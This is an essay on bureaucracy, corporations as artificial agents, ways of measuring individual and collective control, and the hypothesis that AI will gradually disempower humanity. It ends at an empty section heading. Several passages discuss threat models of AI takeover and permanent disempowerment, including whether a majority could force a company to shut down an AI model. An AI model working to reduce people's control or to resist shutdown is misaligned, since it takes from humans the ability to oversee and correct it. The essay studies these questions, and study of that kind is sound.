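# Large institutions, individual control and the effect of AI

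## The claim and where it comes from

Large institutions, chiefly companies and government departments, make many of the decisions that shape a person's life, such as who gets a loan, a visa, a hospital appointment or a seat on an aeroplane. Since the early twentieth century, sociologists have argued that these institutions run on rules that the people inside them cannot easily set aside, and that individuals lose control over their lives as a result. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now go further and argue that corporations and states already behave like artificial agents, and that AI will add to their power. Others answer that people who live among large institutions are richer, healthier and freer than their ancestors were.

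A missed flight illustrates the dispute. In *A bad (computer) system will beat a good person every time*, North (2022) describes taking his wife and four-year-old son to Heathrow for a British Airways flight to Cape Town, which had been delayed from 10:30 in the evening to 11:30 the next morning. At the desk, the family learned that they had a booking, with seats and special meals, but no tickets, because the airline had never taken the payment. The check-in agent wanted to fix this but had no direct line to the ticketing staff, so she rang the public number from her own mobile and spent nearly two hours on hold, first with the wrong team and then with the right one. The colleague who finally answered could not issue the tickets, because the software blocked ticketing for flights that had already left and was still using the original departure time. The plane was still at the terminal, but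 it left without the family.

The airline rebooked the family for the following night. By morning that booking had been cancelled too, because a second rule cancels the rest of a journey when a passenger does not board the first flight. This time an employee and his supervisor managed to reverse the cancellation. The family lost three days of a thirteen-day holiday.

This raises three questions. The first is whether institutions have aims of their own. None of the staff who dealt with the tickets wanted the family to stay in London, yet the airline's rules kept them there. The airline as a whole may have been pursuing something, such as lower costs (it had removed the ticketing specialists who used to work beside the desks), or somebody may have written a bad rule. The second is whether institutions have reduced individual control, meaning a person's ability to bring about the outcomes that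 matter to them through their own choices. North had very little control for two days, but he was trying to get from London to the far end of Africa on loyalty points, an overnight journey that nobody could have made a century earlier at any price. The third is whether AI would speed up the trend or reverse it. An airline could replace the check-in agent with software, leaving nobody at the desk who even wanted to help, but a passenger could also use software to wait in the phone queue and argue for him.

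Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A badly drafted rule can take away a person's control even when the institution has no aims, and an institution with aims of its own might still leave its customers better able to run their lives.

### Weber on bureaucracy

The sociological half of the claim goes back mainly to the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). In the sense that comes from his work, a bureaucracy is an organisation, in government or business, that works through written rules, fixed offices, files and a chain of command. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, stress that Weber was describing an ideal type, a deliberately pure model for comparison with real organisations. His widow published his account of bureaucracy in 1921/22.

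Weber's chapter *Bureaucracy* (English translation 1968) sets out the features of a bureaucracy. Rules fix what each office does and what orders it may give. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and anyone who objects to a decision can appeal to a higher office. The organisation works through files, which it keeps, and officials own neither their equipment nor their posts. They are specialists by training, and the job takes up their whole working life. They also settle matters by general rule, so an agency with the power to regulate something may not, in principle, issue a separate command for each person. Weber contrasted this with older kinds of rule, in which a lord granted privileges and favours one at a time. He applied the description to public and private organisations alike, and regarded the largest capitalist firms as model bureaucracies.

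British Airways fits the description rather well. Ticketing was not the check-in agent's job, one team handled bookings made with loyalty points and another handled the rest, and the departure time on file was the one that counted.

Later critics focused on the impersonality of bureaucracy. Officials in a bureaucracy decide "without regard for persons", and Weber wrote that a bureaucracy comes closer to perfection the more it is "dehumanized", meaning the more it keeps love, hatred and other unpredictable feelings out of official business. He thought a modern market economy needed this impersonality because people who trade and invest want to know in advance how an official will decide.

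Weber was certain that bureaucracy worked better than what came before it. The main alternative was administration by notables, people of standing who did public business as a sideline, often without pay. They were slower and less precise, and their delays cost the public money even where their labour was free. Weber wrote that bureaucracy compares with such arrangements as machine production compares with production by hand. He made the same comparison in a speech in Vienna (Weber 1909, *Max Weber on Social "Bureaucratization"*), but then told his audience that this superiority was beside the point. Every worker, he said, was turning into a small cog whose one ambition was to become a slightly bigger cog. He thought nobody could stop this, and he wanted to know how to protect some part of human life from it.

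In the chapter on bureaucracy he also conceded, in a parenthesis, that the apparatus makes it harder for officials to handle each case in the way that suits it best, but he set the point aside as belonging elsewhere. North's missed flight is an example of this problem.

Weber's writing supports two answers to the question of whether a bureaucracy has aims of its own. He held that, like a tool, it will work for anybody who gains control of it. An occupying army need only change the top officials, and the rest carry on as before. But he also wrote that officials share an interest in keeping the bureaucracy going, and that they protect their position by keeping their knowledge secret, so that the minister or parliament nominally in charge is like an amateur facing experts. He said that whether the power of bureaucracy was growing wherever bureaucracy spread was an open question, to be settled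 country by country.

### The "iron cage"

The phrase "iron cage", which most people connect with Weber, comes from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who used it to translate *stahlhartes Gehäuse* in his 1930 English version of Weber's *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*. Baehr (2001), in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"*, argues that "shell as hard as steel" is the accurate translation. The passage is about the modern economic order, not bureaucracy. Weber wrote that the Puritans chose to work in a calling, whereas we have to, because an economy based on machine production determines the lives of everyone born into it. One Puritan preacher thought concern for possessions should lie on the shoulders like a light cloak, but in Weber's account it had become a hard shell.

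Baehr therefore considers the common expression "iron cage of bureaucracy" a mistake. It is a small one, because Weber did apply *Gehäuse* to administration in a 1917 essay. He called bureaucratic organisation a "living machine" which, together with the lifeless machines of the factory, was building the shell of a future serfdom. He did not expect abolishing private business to help, because state officials would then rule alone and workers would have no rival power to turn to.

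The choice between "cage" and "shell" matters more than the choice between "iron" and "steel", because a prisoner in a cage keeps his powers and wants to get out, while a shell is part of the animal that lives in it. On Baehr's reading, Weber's great fear was that people would fit the order around them so well that they would be satisfied with it and think themselves the summit of civilisation. If Baehr is right, asking people whether they feel in control of their lives could miss the loss Weber had in mind.

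### Corporations, automated procedures and AI agents

A corporation is a legal form, distinct from a bureaucracy. A tax office is a bureaucracy but not a business corporation, and a plumber who trades through a limited company has hardly any bureaucracy. *Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017) lists five features that business corporations share nearly everywhere: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management under a board, and ownership by investors.

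Legal personality means that the law treats a company as a person separate from its owners and staff. Many large American companies incorporate under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which allows a corporation to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. A passenger's contract is therefore with the airline, not with its shareholders or the woman at the desk. The statute also gives a corporation perpetual existence by default. Shareholders can sell their shares but cannot withdraw their portion of the assets at will, so the business carries on when its owners change.

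Limited liability means that shareholders do not have to pay the company's debts personally. Someone who buys £1,000 of shares can lose at most £1,000, unless they commit misconduct themselves. Armour and colleagues explain that this is useful because an investor who risked everything would want to watch the business closely, whereas one with a fixed maximum loss can spread money over many companies and leave managers to run them. Limited liability lets companies raise capital cheaply, but it also means that many of a large company's owners do not supervise it.

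None of this shows that a corporation has a mind. Armour and colleagues call legal personality a "handy label" for a bundle of rules about property, authority and lawsuits, and they see no reason to infer that corporations share other attributes of persons. Delaware law does not even require a company to have a particular aim, since its founding certificate may give its purpose as any lawful activity. Whether corporations have aims in some other sense is a question about how they behave rather than about law.

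An automated procedure is a set of rules that a machine applies to decide a case without anyone judging it. Weber knew the idea as a caricature of the law courts, in which the judge was an automaton that took in documents and fees at the top and dropped a verdict out at the bottom. He remarked that lawyers angrily rejected this picture, perhaps because a consistently bureaucratic court would come close to it. The two rules that caught North were of this kind. Under the first, no ticket is issued after the scheduled departure time; under the second, a passenger who does not board has the remaining flights cancelled. A clerk applying the first rule by hand can look out of the window and see that the plane is still there. If she has the authority to act on what she sees, she has discretion, the freedom to judge a case instead of applying a rule mechanically. Software that checks only the scheduled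 time allows no discretion unless its designers have built in an override.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. An agent told to get three people to Cape Town by Friday might search for flights, fill in the forms, notice that no ticket had arrived and call the airline. Unlike in an automated procedure, nobody has written down each step beforehand. An agent could therefore, in principle, do work that used to require an official's discretion, but its decisions may also be harder to predict than those of a fixed rule.

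### From sociology to AI

The comparison between organisations and thinking machines is about as old as the computer industry. In the 1950s Stafford Beer, who applied the theory of control systems to management, argued that organisations are best regarded as artificial intelligences, because they make decisions that differ from anything their members intend. Davies (2024), in *The Unaccountability Machine*, revived Beer's work and added the idea of the accountability sink, an arrangement that stops complaints from reaching anyone who could change the decision. Hannah Arendt had made the same point in political philosophy in 1970, when she described bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody", a system of offices in which no person can be held responsible.

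Writers on AI adopted both ideas. Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, treats modern states and corporations as artificial agents that came before AI and then built it. Heidelberg (2026), in *Obeying Nobody*, argues that AI takes Weber's impersonality to its technical conclusion, with procedure replacing human judgement. Irimia and Foster (2025), in *Rule by Algorithm*, trace bureaucracy from rule by desk, the word's literal meaning, through rule by computer to rule by AI, and expect each new tool to bring its own errors. Much of their material is novels, cartoons and films, which are better evidence of how long people have feared the machine-run office than of how often the fear came true. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment goes further than any of these works. It holds that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI takes over what humans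 do in them.

### The opposing view

The economist DeLong (2024) calls our institutions "alien leviathans that boss us around", but says they have also made us "fabulously rich compared to previous generations". The opposing view rests mainly on this second point. Runciman, despite his worries, grants that modern states and corporations helped to more than double life expectancy and to make education and leisure, once the privileges of an elite, widely accessible. Someone who is alive at sixty, can read, and has savings and a choice of employers can bring about far more of what matters to them than a farm labourer of 1800 could, even though no software made decisions about the labourer.

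Before bureaucracy, people did not govern themselves, and very often they answered to masters. Weber observed that equality before the law and protection against arbitrary power both require impersonal administration, because the older alternative depended on the lord's sympathy and favour. Officials who can bend rules to help someone can also bend them to do harm. Seen this way, North ran into bad software at a company that had flown him reliably for years. He concluded much the same. He advises writing better rules and giving staff more room to act, and he said he would go on flying with British Airways.

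This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks large institutions have made people worse off, but a weaker one to Weber. He warned in 1917 that people would submit to the new serfdom if they came to regard good administration and provision for their needs as the only thing that counted.

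## What it means for a person to have control

Weber's warning makes sense only if a person can be well provided for and still lack control. This is plainly possible in extreme cases, such as a decent prison, which feeds and houses everyone in it. Ordinary life is harder to judge because people use "control" to mean at least five different things, and one can increase while another decreases.

### Five kinds of control

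The simplest kind of control is having many options for what to do or have. Philosophers often call this power-to, which Bales (2024) defines in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* as the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. Bales concentrates on the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning. When DeLong says that institutions have made us rich, he is mostly talking about options.

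A person with many options may still lack the power to decide among them. Suppose a hospital used to let patients choose between two treatments for a disease. It now has six, and a protocol assigns one based on test results. The patient is more likely to get a treatment that works, but she no longer chooses it. In the past, patients commonly had a choice but no effective options. A patient in 1850 could hire any doctor he could afford, but no doctor could cure tuberculosis.

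A person can make fewer decisions without having less control. Someone who hires an accountant makes fewer decisions about her taxes and probably gets the result she wants more often. She keeps control as long as she can tell whether the accountant is doing a good job and can dismiss him if he isn't.

Felt control is a person's sense that what they do makes a difference. In *The Human Agency Paradox*, Bray argues that Americans have far more technology to choose from than they used to, but that millions of them feel less in control. This claim needs survey data to support it. People can also have more or less control than they feel they have. A pedestrian who presses a disconnected crossing button feels some control but has none, while a benefit claimant who doesn't know she can appeal has more control than she thinks.

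People can also share in collective decisions, as voters, union members or residents of a block of flats. *Human empowerment in an AI society* suggests that many unions, churches and similar bodies are now run by professionals, while their members pay a monthly fee and no longer take part. A union run by full-time negotiators may well win better pay than one run by volunteers, which would give its members more options even though they had lost their say in the union's decisions.

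The last kind of control is freedom from another's arbitrary power, which the philosopher Philip Pettit calls non-domination. Bales explains that one person has power over another if they can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. This is often harmless. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players have agreed to it and the coach is working for their benefit. Power becomes domination when it is illegitimate, for instance because the holder could use it against the other person's interests. On Pettit's view, the holder need not actually use it. A landlord who could evict a tenant at will dominates her even if he is kind and never evicts her.

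Bales accepts that some people might deny that merely being under such power disempowers someone. A tenant whose landlord could evict her but doesn't has arguably lost nothing. The usual answer is that she has to be careful not to annoy her landlord, whereas a tenant with a secure lease does not.

Non-domination is the kind of control that rigid rules protect best. The software at Heathrow stranded North's family, but no employee could have used it to settle a grudge. Giving staff more discretion would get more passengers like North to Cape Town, but it would also make passengers depend more on the goodwill of whoever is at the desk. A right of appeal would limit that dependence. However, rigid rules protect passengers only from the staff, because the airline can rewrite the rules when it likes.

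### One vote among many

A natural measure of a person's share in a collective decision is the chance that their vote settles it. Take a yes-or-no vote in which n other people each vote by tossing a fair coin, with n even so that they can tie. One more vote decides the result only if the others split exactly in half. They can vote in 2ⁿ equally likely ways, and the chance is the number of those ways that are even splits, divided by 2ⁿ. With two others it is 2/4, or one half, and with four it is 6/16, or 0.375. For larger numbers a standard approximation gives

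√(2/(πn)),

which is about 0.08 for n = 100 and 0.0008 for n = 1,000,000. A person who moves from the small electorate to the large one has a hundredth of the influence on the result, although nobody has taken any right away from them. Scale alone does it.

Whether this is a loss depends on what else changes. Suppose that only 100 of a town's 10,000 adults can vote, and the town then extends the vote to everyone. Each original voter's chance of deciding the result falls from 0.08 to 0.008, but the chance for each of the other 9,900 rises from zero to 0.008. Decisions made by larger electorates can also affect more people. If a decision affects everyone who votes on it, the chance of being decisive multiplied by the number of people affected is about 8 in an electorate of 100 and about 800 in an electorate of a million. This increase matters to a voter who cares about the public good, but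 it matters little to one who only wants a bypass moved away from his own house.

Being decisive is also different from getting what one wants. If 60% of a large electorate reliably want the same thing, no single vote decides the outcome, but that 60% get their way every time. If a million other voters instead choose by coin toss, a voter gets their preferred result 50.04% of the time, barely more often than if they had stayed at home.

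This result depends heavily on the coin-tossing assumption. If each of the million others is even slightly more likely to vote yes than no, say 51% to 49%, the chance of a tie drops to roughly one in 10⁹⁰. Someone who has no idea which way opinion leans, and therefore treats every possible split as equally likely, should put the chance at 1/(n + 1), or about one in a million. In that case the number of people affected and the chance of deciding cancel out, so the expected effect of a vote is about the same in a large electorate as in a small one. The formula is best read as describing how influence shrinks with size when opinion is evenly balanced, and it is of little use for estimating a voter's influence in an actual election.

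Outside elections, too, each person has less influence when many others are involved. *Human empowerment in an AI society* gives the example of a job with a great many applicants. The employer relies on simple signals such as years of education, so applicants spend longer studying than the work requires. Each applicant has less control over where they end up, but the economy may still benefit because a larger pool makes it more likely that the right person gets the job.

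### Influence measured in bits

Most of what people do has many possible outcomes, not just two like a vote. In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a more general measure, called empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Nearly everyone says yes, including people with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew adds to what they could do.

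Formally, empowerment is the maximum mutual information between a person's actions and what they later observe:

empowerment = max I(A; S), taken over all ways of choosing the action A.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the action A reduces uncertainty about the later outcome S. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A lift with eight buttons that reliably lead to eight different floors gives its passenger log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A complaints office that sends the same letter whatever anyone writes gives 0 bits, and adding boxes to its form would not change that. If six of the eight boxes on another form lead to the same refusal and the other two each lead to a different result, the person filling it in has three possible outcomes, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits.

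An unreliable procedure can give a person partial control. If an official grants what a person asks for nine times in ten and does the opposite the rest of the time, a yes-or-no request carries 0.53 bits of information, instead of the 1 bit it would carry if the official always granted it. If the official got it right only half the time, the request would carry no information, because the outcome would not depend on what the person asked for.

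Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment is about potential influence, so a person who never uses the lift still has the 3 bits. They also require that the person can perceive the effect. A citizen whose letter changed a policy gains no empowerment from it if they could never find out. They also point out that someone with a mistaken picture of the world will miscalculate their own empowerment, which is a formal version of the gap between felt and actual control. Felt and actual control are still connected. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people performing a control task found low empowerment frustrating and did better when they had more of it.

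The measure is weak because it treats all distinguishable outcomes alike. Choosing among a phone's 64 ringtones counts as 6 bits, while choosing whether to have an operation counts as 1. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that this is a general problem. An assistant programmed to maximise a person's empowerment can give them endless influence over things they do not care about, even when it could instead let them reach every goal they might have.

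They compare empowerment with a goal-based measure that Jobst Heitzig and a co-author derived earlier. To calculate it, one takes the probability that the person would attain each goal on a list if they tried, raises each probability to a fixed power (larger than 1, to favour reliable success), adds the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. If the person is certain to attain each of eight goals, the result is 3, the same as for the lift. If they have an even chance of attaining each one and the power is 2, the result is 1.

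The two measures differ if someone rewires the lift so that every button leads to the wrong floor. The buttons still reach eight floors, so empowerment is still 3 bits, but a visitor who trusts the labels never arrives where she meant to go. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that being able to attain many different goals requires some empowerment, but that empowerment does not guarantee any ability to attain goals. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* illustrates this with an unlabelled remote control for the universe. A reader of that post added that software for editing raw sound waves can produce anything a piano can and much more, but most people can make far more music with the piano.

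Individual control, defined as a person's ability to use their choices to bring about the outcomes that matter to them, is therefore closer to the measure based on goals. That measure requires somebody to write a list of goals. Empowerment does not, which makes it useful for detecting the worst cases. A procedure with 0 bits of empowerment cannot help a person, whatever their goals are.

### Individual and collective, relative and absolute

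Both measures above describe one person's control. Collective control is the ability of people acting together to decide what an institution or a society does, and it is not the sum of their individual control. In the coin-tossing election, a voter who cannot see the other votes has about 0.46/n bits of empowerment over the result. The total for all n voters is therefore about 0.46 bits, however large the electorate is. But voters acting together control the result completely, which is 1 bit of empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes more generally that the formula for one agent does not extend directly to several agents who affect one another.

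In an arms race, each government controls its own military budget, but none of them can bring about the cheaper peace they would all prefer. They have plenty of individual control but very little collective control. By contrast, a town that votes to close its high street to cars uses collective control to remove an option from each driver.

Humanity as a whole can keep control even when almost every individual has lost it. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. By this definition, humanity would not be disenfranchised if one human dictator made all of those decisions, even though everyone else would have no say. GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, similarly defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing any meaningful influence over the state and direction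 of civilisation. One commenter asked which civilisation he meant, and pointed out that personal autonomy and state sovereignty are control over one's own affairs, not over the whole world. Luxembourg, for example, governs itself despite having almost no influence on world affairs.

It also matters whether disempowerment is relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence falls, though they may still live well. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs. The town's original hundred voters suffered only relative disempowerment, as, on the whole, did the European aristocracy. Matthew Barnett used the example of the aristocracy in a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) to defend the view that a gradual and peaceful decline in human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He observed that aristocrats lost influence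 because of the industrial revolution and that hardly anyone now thinks this was bad.

The comparison shows that losing relative power need not be a disaster for the losers, but it does not establish that the loss is safe. A group with a small share of influence lives well only as long as those who hold the rest allow it, which is what Pettit means by domination.

### The supermajority test

The word "disempowerment" suggests that people now have some control they could lose. A commenter on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* doubted this and proposed two standards for control. The stronger standard is that anything everyone on Earth chose would happen. The weaker one is that a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can make a particular company switch off a data centre and stop running a particular AI model. The commenter argued that people already fail the weaker test because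 legal protections and procedures stand in the way, and that even a supermajority could not do this reliably, and certainly not quickly. If so, critics of gradual disempowerment have a reasonable point when they say that companies already ignore laws, that power is already concentrated, and that AI has little to do with either.

Another participant replied that AI had mattered over the last couple of years, and that the trend goes back further if one includes older technologies for processing information and modelling people, which help turn money into influence. The first commenter thought this broader trend was at most a couple of decades old and confined to parts of the West. David Manheim has traced the trend back to organisations instead. In *All of Davidmanheim's Comments + Replies*, he objects to an account of gradual disempowerment that leaves out the wider shift of power towards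 bureaucratic and corporate systems, which AI would continue. (Whether AI would continue that trend or break with it is a dispute of its own.)

Another reply, in defence of the supermajority, was that if enough American voters cared about the data centre, members of Congress would have a reason to vote their way, the president would probably agree, and a law would follow. A supermajority could fail because it included no powerful people, but on this view that would mean some humans had more power than others, not that humans as a group were being disempowered. The response was that this argument depended heavily on the words "being disempowered", that power could shift quickly from people to superintelligent AI, and that the worry about most people having lost control remained.

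The test is useful, but it mixes up several things. A majority that cannot shut down a data centre by next Tuesday may still be able to do it in three years by winning elections and passing a law. Three years seems a fairer test of collective control, provided the data centre does nothing irreversible in the meantime. The delay also has a purpose, because the courts and property rights that stop a majority from closing a business on a whim also stop it from seizing an unpopular person's house. A society in which any majority could have anything switched off at once would do very badly on non-domination, despite having very strong collective control.

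Passing the test is also weak evidence that any individual has control. If 70% of voters could get the data centre shut down, each of them would still have almost no chance of deciding the matter alone. The commenter who says people never had this control and the one who says they still have it could both be right if the first means individual citizens and the second means the electorate.

### Compared with what?

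Whether people have lost control depends on what the present is compared with. According to *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, the argument that AI threatens the present fit between institutions and people depends on how good that fit is, and anyone who has overestimated it would have to re-examine the rest of the argument. The same applies to estimates of how much control people had in the past.

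Most people today have more control than people did in 1800 by nearly every measure. The United States then held almost 900,000 people in slavery, an extreme form of domination. Under English common law, a married woman's wages belonged to her husband. Few people anywhere could vote, so even one vote in a million would have been an improvement. The clearest exceptions to this gain are people who already had power, and perhaps independent farmers and craftsmen, who decided how to spend their working day. Whether an office worker today has gained control therefore depends on whether she is compared with a slave or a craftsman of 1800.

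Comparing the present with 1950 gives a closer result, but large companies and government departments were already everywhere by then, and Weber had been complaining about them forty years earlier. The comparison can therefore show the effects of later developments, such as software replacing clerks, but not the effects of the arrival of large institutions. The result also depends on whose life in 1950 is considered. An American car worker with a strong union may have had more say at work than his grandchildren do. But in the same year much of the American South kept black citizens from voting, England sent men to prison for having sex with other men, and Britain conscripted its young men.

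Comparing the present with either date does not isolate the effect of institutions, because medicine, technology and the law changed at the same time. Showing that institutions caused a loss of control requires a third baseline, the present as it would have been without them. Nobody can observe that world, and people imagine it very differently. If it has no antibiotics or airliners, the comparison overwhelmingly favours institutions. The comparison favours the critics if small cooperatives would have provided the same things, but the critics have to explain how cooperatives would build airliners.

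Smaller changes are easier to assess. One can compare British Airways today with how it would work if it still had a ticketing specialist beside the check-in desk, or a welfare office with how it would work if staff could override the software. Such comparisons can show how much control a particular rule takes away and whether the institution could have given the same service without it, though they can't settle whether modern people are freer than their ancestors.

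## Whether corporations and states have aims of their own

British Airways used to keep ticketing specialists beside its check-in desks, and one of them could probably have got North's family onto their flight. Perhaps a manager removed the specialists after underestimating how often passengers would need them. If someone pointed out the mistake, the airline could bring them back. But perhaps any airline under pressure to cut costs ends up removing such people, whoever manages it, in which case persuading one manager would achieve little. Writers who say that institutions have aims of their own usually have this kind of pressure in mind, though some claim far more than others.

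The most modest claim is that institutions behave as if they were pursuing a target, such as revenue, even if nobody has that target in mind. A bolder claim is that they are agents that form judgements and act on them. The boldest is that they are already a kind of artificial intelligence.

### From optimisers to "slow AI"

An optimiser is a process that repeatedly steers outcomes towards some target, whether or not anyone chose the target. In the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander says that evolution optimises for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability. He counts corporations as optimisers too. He points out that everyone at Facebook knows its users enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

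The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, takes much the same view of markets, bureaucracies and democracies. He thinks they are not intelligent and make no choices of their own, yet they show tendencies that nobody can easily reduce to the desires of particular people. He compares them to a Ouija board, where the pointer moves under many hands and seems to have a will. (He says the same of language models. That is harder to defend now that AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves, but his point about markets and bureaucracies does not depend on it.)

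The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who often writes with Farrell, wrote in Three-Toed Sloth's *On Shoggothim* (2023) that the market, the corporation and the state are information-processing systems that "actually run on human beings". Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as social technology* (2026) describes how each system replaces a complicated reality with a crude summary, such as a price, an official category or an opinion poll. A car-battery manufacturer needs to know what lithium costs but does not need to understand lithium mining. The summary leaves most things out, so people whose circumstances it omits can find the system monstrous, though on this account it does not intend to harm them. Farrell and Shalizi hold that markets and bureaucracies have nothing one could reasonably call intentions, even though people have always talked about them as if they were intelligent beings.

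In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) argues that corporations are agents. He uses the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which counts a thing as an agent if it senses its surroundings and has some means of acting on them. In his view, corporations meet this definition and also have goals and make plans to reach them. They keep some of their knowledge in databases and memos, but most of it is in the heads of their staff. They reason through business processes, in which colleagues check one person's proposal against the company's priorities before anyone acts on it. Kuipers puts governments, unions and churches in the same category. He doubts that any of them are conscious and denies that they have a conscience. For corporations, he prefers the term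 "legal agent" to "legal person".

Even a thermostat meets the textbook definition of an agent, because it senses the temperature and turns on the heating. Runciman uses it as his example of a machine that acts with no knowledge of what it is doing. If a company is an agent only in the way a thermostat is, Kuipers has added little to the claim that companies are optimisers.

Kuipers's better argument is about Apple, which got rid of its founder Steve Jobs in 1985. He reasons that this could not have happened if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. That shows that Apple was not Jobs, but not that it was anything more than the directors and managers who sided against him. Kuipers grants that the firing could be described as office politics, but argues that office politics is how a company makes decisions, much as competing signals between neurons determine what a brain does. But the same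 could be said of a family arguing about where to go on holiday. A more convincing example would be a group whose judgement differs from what its members think.

Runciman also ends up calling the state an agent, after rejecting "robot" and "AI". He begins with Thomas Hobbes, who compared the state to an automaton in *Leviathan* (1651) and wanted a machine that would work even with a fool in charge. Runciman rejects "robot" because nobody can see or touch the state, and "AI" because Hobbes never credited it with intelligence and thought that groups tended to be stupider than the people in them. In Runciman's view, the state is superhuman because of the scale of what it can do.

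Some writers have applied the term "artificial intelligence" to organisations, as Stafford Beer did in the 1950s. Quiet Babylon's 2013 blog post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* put the claim in its title. (The "singularity" is a supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence and transform the world.) At a hackers' congress in December 2017, the science fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations very old, very slow AIs. He dated their arrival to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee.

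Stross compared companies to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the solar system into paperclips because making them is its only goal. In his account, companies may make cars or sell life insurance, but they all share an implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because those that fail to do so go bust or are taken over by bigger ones.

Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang (2017), begins *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* with Elon Musk's version of the story, in which a strawberry-picking AI covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that a machine could be so clever and never stop to ask whether its plan was a good idea, until he realised that corporations were already like this. He concedes that corporations do not run themselves and that the people in charge are presumably capable of stopping to think, but he complains that capitalism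 does not reward them for it. One could accept this claim about incentives without believing that a company is an AI.

In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), DeLong applies the label "slow-AI" most broadly, to markets, bureaucracies, democracies, corporations, professions and even ideologies, but makes the weakest claim about them. He uses the term for rules and norms that process information and coordinate millions of people, not for artificial intelligence in the sense of a neural network.

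### When a group disagrees with its members

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit provide the kind of example Kuipers lacks. Their "discursive dilemma" shows that a group can be forced into a judgement that most of its members reject.

Suppose three airline managers are deciding whether to keep a ticketing specialist at the check-in desks. They agree to keep the post if ticketing failures strand enough passengers to matter (p) and a specialist at the desks would fix most of these failures (q). Otherwise, they will abolish it.

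| | p: failures matter | q: a specialist would fix them | p and q: keep the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's decisions are inconsistent even though each manager's views are consistent. If the managers record each vote in the minutes, they will have resolved that the failures matter, that a specialist would fix them, and that the post should be cut, although they had agreed that the first two findings would be enough reason to keep it.

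The managers have to give something up. If they vote only on p and on q and accept the conclusion that follows, they keep the post, although Ben and Carla both think they should abolish it. If they vote only on the post, they abolish it but have no agreed reason to give a stranded passenger, since a majority rejects each of the possible reasons. Letting Anna decide everything would be consistent, but it would no longer be a group decision.

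A cleverer voting system does not solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a procedure cannot meet all of the following conditions at once:

- it works for every combination of consistent individual views;
- it gives every member the same weight;
- it settles each proposition by the same rule, looking only at the votes on that proposition;
- it always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements.

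The dilemma can be common. If three people each toss one coin to decide whether to accept p and another to decide on q, six of the 64 equally likely results, or about 9%, have the pattern in the table. The dilemma can be much more common in a large group. If 60% accept p, 60% accept q, and people's views on one are unrelated to their views on the other, then only 36% accept both, so the majority accepts each proposition but rejects their combination. This happens whenever support for each proposition lies between 50% and about 71% (the square root of one half). In practice, people who accept one proposition tend to accept the other, which makes the dilemma less frequent. If the same 60% accept both p and q, it doesn't arise.

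Pettit thinks this gives some groups minds of their own. A board that accepted p in January and q in March may have to decide about the post in June. If it follows the majority in June, it contradicts its own record, which is a problem because people who deal with a company or a court need it to stand by what it said before. If it sticks to its record, it acts on a judgement that two of its three members reject. The board is then a group agent, meaning that it forms and acts on judgements that are not simply those of its members.

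"A mind of its own" is a strong phrase for this, since every vote came from a person, the managers chose the procedure, and Ben and Carla can reopen the January decision if they dislike where it led. Whoever sets the agenda also has a good deal of power. A chair can keep the specialist by asking for votes on p and q, or abolish the post by asking only about the post. The group's apparent judgement may therefore be the chair's.

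Lawyers have had a version of this argument about companies. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) describes three theories of the corporation. The aggregate theory treats it as shorthand for a set of people who have agreed to act together, the fiction theory treats it as a creation of the state, and the realist theory holds that it acquires interests and an identity of its own. Chesterman says that the realist theory is more popular with theorists and sociologists than with judges and legislators, and maintains that a corporation's decisions can ultimately be traced to human beings. The dilemma is compatible with that, but it makes the tracing less satisfying, because an investigator could trace the decision to keep the specialist back to three people and find that two of them were against it.

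The dilemma also concerns judgements rather than aims. Anna, Ben and Carla might all want to look after passengers cheaply, and nothing in the table implies that the airline has any other aim. Evidence that an institution can pursue something its members do not want has to come from its behaviour over many decisions.

### Selection and measured targets

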